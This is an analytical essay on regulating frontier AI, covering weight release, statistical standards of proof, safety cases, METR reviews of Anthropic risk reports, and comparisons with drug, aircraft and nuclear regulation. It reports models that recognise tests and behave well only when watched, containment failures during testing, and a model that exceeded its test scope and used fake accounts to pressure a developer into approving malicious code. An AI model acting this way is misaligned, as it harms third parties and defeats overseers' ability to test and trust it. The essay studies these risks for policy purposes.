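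Publishing weights is the clearest irreversible act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) warns that users may later find abilities in the model that its developer missed, so a safety finding made at publication can become outdated when it is too late to withdraw the model. In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations wants companies to demonstrate safety before they release models more openly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats irreversible release as a gap in regulation separate from the lack of safety evidence for releases in general.

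Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that restrictions on publishing them could slow research on safety and on how models work. Giving researchers supervised access, which the company could revoke, would preserve some of that research but reach fewer people. Withholding weights may also delay harm only briefly. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model, withholding weights only postpones the harm, although a few months could still help defenders repair vulnerable software.

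Theft of a model's weights is as permanent as publishing them, so holding a model for study is less safe than it looks. If there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights during the wait, and a stolen dangerous model also causes a loss of 100, waiting is worth 8 instead of 9. That is no better than publishing immediately, though better security would restore the advantage of waiting.

### What a bar on training would prevent anyone from learning

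Many important facts about a model do not exist until someone trains it. MIRI quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that predicting a model's capabilities before training it is a "fun guessing game".

If the only way to learn whether a model is safe is to study it after training, a bar on training prevents that learning, while a bar on release does not. In the two-period example, a company that trains the model and holds it for study has an option worth 9. A company barred from training until the second period learns nothing new in the meantime. Publishing the model then would be worth −1, so its best choice is to publish nothing, which is worth 0.

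This argument assumes that training and study are reversible. Suppose instead that a training run has a probability r of causing a loss of 100 before anyone has studied the model, perhaps because the model breaks into outside systems and does irreparable damage. Training and holding the model is then worth 9(1 − r) − 100r. This is about 3.6 at r = 5% and negative above about 8%. The cut-off would be higher if the benefits lasted longer, and much lower if the loss were human extinction.

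The testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta show that containment can fail, but they don't provide a value for r, because a break-in that a company can detect and clean up is very different from a permanent loss of control.

Delaying a training run has option value if the delay reduces r or the chance of theft. A company can use existing models to test its isolation, monitoring and security, and Anthropic's six-week postponement was partly meant to improve security. The company can also learn something about alignment from those models, though it is uncertain how much will carry over to a more capable one. Checks at intervals during a run could reveal more while limiting what is at stake. But if the regulator wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, and nobody can reliably predict it, another six weeks without training will not help the regulator find out.

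## What counts as proof that a model is safe

Once a model exists, its developer can test it, but a regulator still has to decide which results are good enough. When people ask for "proof" of safety, they may have any of four things in mind:

- **Mathematical proof** establishes with certainty that a statement follows from its assumptions.
- **Statistical evidence** puts a probable limit on how often something goes wrong.
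- **A safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- **A finding of acceptable risk** is a regulator's decision to tolerate the danger that remains.

A safety case may contain both proofs and test results. But even with perfect evidence about the size of a danger, a regulator could not decide whether to accept it without also considering what society would lose by refusing.

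### Mathematical proof

To prove that a model is safe, a developer must first find a precise statement whose truth would be evidence of safety, and then prove it. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, points out that computers can check such a proof even when it is too complicated for people to follow. Finding the right statement is harder, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not help anyone make a biological weapon".

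Much of the existing work concerns *certified robustness*, proving that a small change to a model's input will not change its output. Such a proof does not show that the original output was safe. In 2024, few formal guarantees of any safety property existed for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted how practical these methods are even for more modest software.

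Proofs may be more useful for the hardware and code around a model. A developer might prove that the software isolating a training run is free of a certain type of flaw. Such a proof would not protect against someone misconfiguring the software, which is how a Meta model reached the internet during testing.

### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose that approving a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss H if it is dangerous, while refusing it brings neither. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, the expected value of approval is B(1 − p) − Hp. A regulator that maximises expected value should therefore approve the model only when

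p < B/(B + H).

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the cut-off is 50%, which resembles the civil standard of proof. If the harm would be 99 times as large, the cut-off is 1%. The formula gives the cut-offs given earlier for starting a training run (B = 30 and H = 990, so 2.9%) and for publishing a model's weights (B = 20 and H = 100, so 16.7%).

B is the benefit lost by refusing the model, so the standard of proof depends on the alternative to approval. If the harm, H, is 1,000 and permanent refusal would lose a benefit of 100, the regulator should approve the model if the probability of danger is below 9.1%. If a short delay would prevent the harm and lose a benefit of only 1, the regulator should insist on the delay unless the probability is below 0.1%.

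Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, puts the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" at a probability above 99% but below 100%. The version of the precautionary principle he calls "super-strong" demands proof of harmlessness, which means 100% certainty. The formula gives 100% only if the harm is infinite or the benefit is zero.

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, analyses the problem with *signal detection theory*, a statistical method for making decisions from noisy measurements. Applied to AI models, it works as follows. A regulator sees a test score. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap, so any passing mark will sometimes block a safe model or let through a dangerous one. The regulator should block a model when the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable its score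 would be if it were dangerous than if it were safe, exceeds

(probability safe ÷ probability dangerous) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing).

These are the probabilities before the test. If the two costs are B and H, this rule is equivalent to blocking the model when the probability that it is dangerous, given the test result, is above B/(B + H).

The method also shows how much depends on the quality of the test, which Kaivanto measures by d′. This is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the cut-off is 1%. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the results are:

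| d′ | Chance that a dangerous model scores above a safe one | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 92% | 42% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 98% | 76% | 1.1% |

With the weakest test, the regulator has to reject 97% of the safe models to keep out the dangerous ones. A strict standard can therefore amount to a near-ban until the science improves enough to make it workable.

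Kaivanto interprets the weak reading of the precautionary principle as an extreme case, in which the costs are so unequal that the regulator should intervene whatever today's experiments show. At the opposite extreme, the regulator should allow the technology without waiting for better evidence. Between the two, he recommends waiting and monitoring. He also explains why debates become polarised when people stop trusting the science. Someone who thinks the tests are worthless takes d′ to be zero and judges only by their own view of the costs and prior probabilities.

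He doubts that regulators can apply his model to general-purpose AI, because nobody can list all its uses or, therefore, work out the costs of error. Regulators can't set a precise cut-off without those costs, but they can set a rough one. If the harm would be at least 10,000 times the benefit, the probability of danger must be below about 0.01%. A developer that can only show it is below 1% has clearly failed, even if the true ratio is uncertain.

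### What clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p to get the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large n, this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

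| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular model. If people give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, which is tolerable if the failures are rude answers but not if they are serious cyberattacks.

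If each trial lasts an hour, 10,000 copies of the model running at once could finish three million trials in under two weeks. It is harder to make the trials independent and representative. Three million small variations on 1,000 scenarios may reveal little more than the original 1,000, which can only support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Testers also have to recognise failures, and they cannot safely recreate the real circumstances in which a model might cause a catastrophe.

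The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% are informative, so the bound on its failure rate in use rises from 3/n to 30/n. If it recognises every test, a clean record provides no bound. Testers usually don't know what fraction a model recognises.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

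Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Better training would be good news about real use, but if the models behaved better because they recognized the test, the improvement might disappear outside it. Even if everyone agreed that training was the cause, 43 clean runs would leave an upper bound of about 7% on the rate of misbehavior.

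### When the safety argument may be wrong

Developers cannot count their way to very small probabilities, so they have to rely on argument. In 2008, three philosophers examined this problem for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

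P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own estimate.

Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety analysis is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. One safety analysis for a collider on Long Island put the yearly risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion, but it took about 30 steps to reach that estimate. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance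 of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument, which relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but experts had approved the collider on a flawed argument.

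A case for safety is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments. A later report on the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes would quickly decay. If they did not, they were unlikely to be able to lose their electric charge, and any danger from charged ones would already have shown up elsewhere in nature. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the danger became realistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in this debate, but the chance that somebody has made a mistake is vastly greater.

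Arguments that a model is safe are often less independent than they look. A developer may say that a model lacks dangerous skills, that it would not misuse them if it had them, and that its safeguards work. If the evidence for all three claims comes from tests that the model can recognise, a single mistake could undermine them all.

### How to build a safety case

A safety case makes the steps of an argument explicit so that others can look for the weak ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and someone with authority, such as a company board or a regulator, makes the decision. The system counts as unsafe unless the argument is convincing, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

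Each case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model:

1. **Scope:** The case describes the model, who can use it and what safeguards it has. It builds in a buffer for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the computation spent on pretraining. Once improvements exceed that buffer, the developer must write a new case.
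2. **Objectives:** The model must have less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
3. **Arguments:** The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries. The developer breaks this claim into a series of dangerous capabilities and argues that the model has none of them.
4. **Evidence:** The developer supplies test results, reports from outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and forecasts of how much the model could improve after release.

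Direct testing cannot in practice show that a model meets this objective, because by the 3/n rule the developer would need 30 million years of use without such a disaster. For a weak model, the case can plausibly rely on an *inability argument*. If the model cannot complete the easier steps in making a pathogen, its developer has good reason to think it cannot manage the whole process. For more capable models, the developer would have to argue that safeguards will work or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure either reliably.

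The possibility that the safety argument is flawed also makes the objective hard to meet. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues thought it would be very bold to claim a chance of error far below 1 in 1,000 for the physicists' safety case, and the science of AI is much less mature than particle physics.

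### What affirmative safety adds

*Affirmative safety* proposes that the regulator set the target for a safety case by listing the types of harm it is worried about and choosing a maximum acceptable risk for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities stay below every limit, instead of waiting for someone else to find a danger. The proposal's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. It does not specify whether these limits apply per model or per year, which could change the total risk many times over, since a company might release several models a year.

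The proposal describes three kinds of technical evidence. *Behavioural evidence* comes from a model's outputs, *cognitive evidence* from its internal workings, and *developmental evidence* from how the developer trained it. Developers would also have to provide evidence about their own security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

Cognitive evidence, which comes from a model's internals, could help with models that recognise when they are being tested. In one proposed experiment, researchers prepare 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when their input suggests that someone is watching. The developer must identify those models from their internals, using only cases in which all the models behave identically. Success would be good evidence that the developer's tools can detect hidden misbehaviour, at least when researchers have deliberately introduced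 it. As of 2024, no research of this kind had produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

Regulators set numerical limits in other industries. American nuclear reactor designs, for example, must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. An AI regulator could choose a similar number, but engineers understand how reactors can fail much better than anyone understands a frontier model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are currently better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. That assumption favours safety cases, because the developer proposes the method and the regulator criticises it.

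### Safety from the start of development

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. In their view, the typical AI version concludes that a model is safe to deploy because its developer tested it at the end of development and found nothing wrong. An aircraft manufacturer also runs tests, but its case for safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout development. A proper safety case begins with a system's design and continues until the system is retired.

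In one procedure, the developer first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces any it cannot eliminate, and finally names someone responsible for accepting or rejecting the remaining risk. For biological and similar weapons, the developer might first try to remove dangerous information from the pretraining data, which is too vast to clear completely. It might then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add another safeguard for those that still get through, and record the remaining risk. British regulation requires that this risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a developer may stop only when the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

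Feakins and colleagues are right that a developer who looks for danger only at the end misses chances to prevent it. Records from earlier stages can also provide evidence independent of the final tests. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can calculate how a wing will behave from the shape they choose, while AI developers choose a training process and then have to find out what it produced. A careful process makes a safe model more likely but doesn't show that the model is safe. And when the possible harm is human extinction, almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate, so a developer could rarely use the British test alone to decide when to stop.

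If a safety case should begin with the design, as the critique argues, a regulator should ask for the first part of it before training. OpenAI already has safety-case guidelines that cover training.

Safety cases can also become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that a company writes to justify decisions it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised the format for its effects on people's thinking and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case should involve collecting evidence throughout development. Whether it does will depend largely on who reviews it.

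### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has come close to publishing a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a longer argument with eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

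METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

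Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. They still criticised the report, which is some evidence of their independence, but a regulator would need firmer guarantees.

A reviewer can think that a model is probably safe and also that the argument for its safety has a substantial chance of being wrong. The reviewer's best guess may be enough for approval if the cut-off for acceptable risk is 10%, but if the cut-off is one in 100,000, approval depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed.

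METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models available in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

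A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes weaker with each new generation. It may justify continuing to use a current model, but it offers little support for training a more capable one. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release. Regular assessments could also show when models have become too capable for the argument to hold.

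### The objection that nobody can prove an absence of danger

Critics of the strong reading object that no amount of evidence can rule out every danger. This is an objection to requiring proof that a model is harmless, but not to requiring proof that it is acceptably safe, because the highest acceptable probability of harm, B/(B + H), is above zero whenever approval has some benefit (B) and the harm (H) is finite.

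Ord and colleagues considered a version of this objection to their own argument, that if every safety argument might be flawed, perhaps nobody could safely drop a pencil. They replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so the imagined disasters from dropping it and not dropping it cancel out, as in the reply to Pascal's wager. They added that independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt until it is small enough for the stakes, though never to zero.

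People can describe plausible ways for a frontier model to cause a catastrophe, which they can't do for a pencil. The objection therefore still has some practical force, because developers may be unable to meet even a finite standard with the evidence available today, and a regulator that insists on it will refuse safe models along with dangerous ones. This is a reason to improve the tests, but not in itself a reason to lower the standard, which depends on the consequences of error rather than on how hard it is to meet.

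A developer in this position can also change what it asks the regulator to approve. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10 or a loss of 10,000, so the probability of danger must be below 0.1%. Offering the same model to a few hundred vetted customers might bring a benefit of 1 or a loss of 20, which raises the cut-off to 4.8%. Evidence that is much too weak to justify publishing the weights could therefore be enough to justify the limited release.

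## Where other technologies place the safety check

A drug company needs much less evidence to give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers than to sell it to millions of patients. Regulators of other dangerous technologies also divide development into stages, but they place the first check at different points.

| Technology | Before anyone makes it | Before anyone tries it | Before sale or regular use |
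|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | No approval needed | Notice of human trials, which the regulator can block | Approval |
| Aircraft (US) | No approval needed for a prototype | Experimental certificate for test flights | Type certificate for the design |
| Nuclear plants (US) | Construction permit | Operating licence, before the owner loads fuel | Same licence |
| Chemicals (EU) | Registration, from one tonne a year | Exemptions for research | Same registration |
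| Modified organisms (EU) | Notification or consent for contained work with microbes | Consent for field trials | Consent for sale |
| Enhanced pathogens (US) | Review before federal funding | Same review | Rarely applies |

In all six cases, whoever wants to go ahead must supply the evidence, which *Affirmative safety* describes as normal for mature high-risk industries. But if the regulator does nothing, some of the systems let them proceed and others don't.

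### Drugs

In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" before sending out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

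A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law did not require any. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and the six they did not recover caused all the deaths.

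The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An application took effect 60 days after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing. Officials could refuse an application because it contained too little information, so the company bore the burden of proof, but only if officials examined the evidence in time. Otherwise, the drug could go on sale without that review.

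This system kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked the application because the testing was inadequate. But the check came before sale, and the law left earlier trials almost unsupervised. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and some 20,000 patients had taken the drug. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy.

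Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* let officials demand animal test results before a company tried a drug on people. The amendments also ended the automatic approval of applications that officials had not acted on. Officials now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stayed off the market in the meantime. Companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

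The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) allows a company to begin testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency stops it. The company needs the FDA's explicit approval only to sell the drug, which puts many more people at risk.

### The benefits and costs of drug approval

The 1962 amendments let economists measure how such rules affect the number of new drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier period, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The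 model predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

Losing those drugs mattered only if they worked. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors gained experience with it, but he found little sign of this. In Seidman's summary of the results, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

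The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline, and he objected that the agency's judgements of importance were subjective. The agency also told the Senate that Americans were not missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. This was nearly a tautology, because the FDA decided which drugs counted as known to be safe and effective. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, when one sceptical official had the power to block them. In 1974, the agency retracted its earlier denials.

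Peltzman's critics had a better argument about the quality of evidence. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* argues that without a referee, companies that run cheap, poor trials will outcompete those that run good ones. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, defended requiring proof before sale, saying that acting against misleading claims afterward cannot protect consumers. He was writing about health products in general, but the elixir is a good example. Peltzman's test for waste also relied on doctors noticing when a drug did not work, which is hard without a controlled trial.

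Peltzman's evidence concerns the 1962 amendments, not the 1938 Act's requirement to show safety before sale. Companies were already subject to that Act when they introduced 41.5 new drugs a year. A law that required AI developers to show safety but not usefulness would be closer to the 1938 Act in that respect, though it could still be expensive if the standard of proof was high.

How strong the evidence for a drug should be depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how large a chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept, given the harm from approving an ineffective drug and the harm from rejecting an effective one. The conventional limit is 2.5%. The best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapies, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. By the same reasoning, the standard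 of proof for an AI model should depend on what society loses by refusing it.

Withholding approval can also push people towards something worse. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, and argued that studies of the FDA should count the unsafe or ineffective treatments people use while they wait. Customers waiting for a regulator to approve one AI model may likewise use another that nobody has checked.

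The best recent evidence comes from medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied established types of device that the FDA had moved to a lighter class of regulation. When devices moved from the strictest class, where approval costs an average of $75 million, to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140–315%. Serious adverse events did not increase significantly. When devices moved from the middle to the lightest class, these events became less common, probably in part because companies lost a legal defence and became easier to sue.

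These results do not support light regulation for every new technology. Rogers found that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase the risk. The safety results are also less certain than those for innovation. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler discussed an earlier version of the study and described its adverse-event figures for the move out of the strictest class as mixed and somewhat noisy.

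### Aircraft

An American aircraft manufacturer can build a prototype without the government's approval, but needs an experimental certificate to fly it. Before the aircraft can enter regular service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for its design. The manufacturer has to use engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights to show that the design complies with each applicable rule. Certifying a new type typically takes five to nine years.

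The rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this figure from the known failure rates of components and the number of backups, because demonstrating it by flying the aircraft would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a certification process for frontier AI modelled on the FAA's, reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That was roughly right for passengers on American airlines at the time, but it is now out of date. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The routes for helicopters and landing jets could bring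 them within about 75 feet of each other vertically. Type certification could not have fixed this routing problem, because it covers aircraft design, not how controllers manage the airspace.

The certification process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people, whose deaths are not counted in statistics for American airlines. In both crashes, software that the FAA had approved as part of the design repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The agency had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months.

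Flying on U.S. airlines remains very safe, but certification is only one reason. Pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and independent accident investigations also contribute, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

### Nuclear plants

Under the traditional American system, a power company needs one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another to operate it. For the construction permit, it submits a preliminary safety analysis of the design and site. For the operating licence, it submits a final analysis that includes emergency plans. The early check is useful because design mistakes are much more expensive to correct after construction. The government could in principle wait until the owner wanted to load fuel, since the concrete shell is not radioactive.

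A permit to build a nuclear plant does not guarantee permission to operate it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973 and cost around $6 billion, but it never entered commercial service, largely because local and state officials refused to support an evacuation plan. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, which settles most questions before construction. Inspectors then check that the finished plant matches the approved design.

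America's worst commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, partly melted the core but caused no confirmed deaths. The industry's financial record is much worse than its safety record. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, built under combined licences, entered service about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Much of the overrun came from poor project management and a weakened supply chain, so it does not measure the cost of regulation.

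An AI company that had already spent billions of dollars on a training run would also put great pressure on a regulator that examined the model only at the end. But a combined licence works because engineers can specify a reactor in advance and inspectors can compare the finished plant with the plans. An AI developer has no equivalent plans showing what its model will be able to do.

### Chemicals and modified organisms

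The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and cites the precautionary principle. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. The required evidence increases with the quantity, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess the substance's safety.

Registration is much weaker than approval. The European Chemicals Agency checks whether a file is complete, and the company can normally begin after three weeks if it hears nothing. Only a small number of especially worrying substances need individual authorisation. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, at a cost of more than €2 billion, and this has given regulators a great deal of information they previously lacked. But when officials examined the files closely, they often found important data missing. A requirement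 for AI developers to file safety reports could have the same weakness if nobody had the time or expertise to read them.

European law on genetically modified organisms distinguishes *contained use*, such as work in a sealed laboratory, from *deliberate release* into the environment. A laboratory must notify the authorities before it first works with modified microbes, and the riskiest work needs explicit consent. Anyone planting a modified crop in a field trial must first submit an environmental risk assessment and obtain consent. Selling the crop requires further approval. Researchers are supposed to relax containment step by step, as evidence from each stage shows that the next is safe.

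This is an attractive model for AI because it lets people study something before releasing it. But European governments have used the system to keep out almost all modified crops, and farmers in the EU grow only one, a type of maize. The German company BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow a potato that produced industrial starch, then gave up on it less than two years after approval. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from existing modified crops was less safe than other food. Much of the delay was political, so better evidence from developers might not have shortened it.

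### Enhanced pathogens

In 2011, news emerged that two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The work could help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in nature, but an escaped virus might start a pandemic. The American government paused funding for certain such experiments in 2014. In 2017, it replaced the pause with a review of research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential.

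Before the government funded the proposal, reviewers asked whether the researchers could work safely, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. This check has to happen before anyone creates the virus because it can infect a laboratory worker as soon as it exists, so an outbreak could begin without anyone selling or releasing it.

The system did not cover privately funded work, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects because it depended on funding agencies to refer them. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether the system prevented an accident or how much useful research it discouraged. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until a stricter policy was ready. Conditions on federal grants would do little to control frontier AI, since private companies pay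 for most of the training.

### An FDA for AI

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons why approval could suit frontier AI. The leading companies develop models in broadly similar stages, and a compute threshold could keep the number of applications small. Approval would also give companies a reason to disclose safety information they now keep private. Most of these reasons suggest that a regulator could manage the work, but where the check should go depends on how AI compares with the other technologies in four respects.

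The right point for a safety check depends partly on whether a technology can do harm before sale. A new drug in a sealed vial can't hurt anyone, and neither can an untested aircraft in a hangar, so regulators let companies make them freely but check them before the first trial or flight. A frontier model can do harm through a break-in during testing or the theft of its weights, so a check only at sale is too late. Whether the check must come before training depends on how dangerous training is. If a model becomes dangerous mainly when it gains access to tools and networks, granting that access is like a first flight. If theft of the weights alone could cause a catastrophe, the model is more like a pathogen, which requires a check before work begins.

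Regulators also need some idea of how the product can fail. Aircraft engineers have studied metal fatigue, icing and engine failure for decades, and can test for each of them. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for frontier models, and *Certified Safe* names the difficulty of writing one as a main obstacle to its own proposal. Rogers's results suggest that early review is most useful at this stage of a technology, even though reviewers know less about what to look for. Drug trials partly solve this problem by exposing a few people first, which can reveal side effects nobody predicted. But a drug trial mostly endangers its participants, whereas a model that escapes or helps someone make a weapon could harm people who never used it.

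Approval is also easier when the product stays the same. The active ingredient in a pill does not change after approval, so the evidence from its trials remains relevant. AI companies keep retraining their models, and customers connect them to new tools. The 737 MAX shows the risk of approving a changing product in stages. Boeing obtained approval for it as a modification of a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. A series of changes that each seem modest can produce something quite different from what the regulator originally examined. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes require a new application, and would need the power to withdraw approval. It would also have to work quickly, because several generations of models could be released in the time it takes to certify an aircraft.

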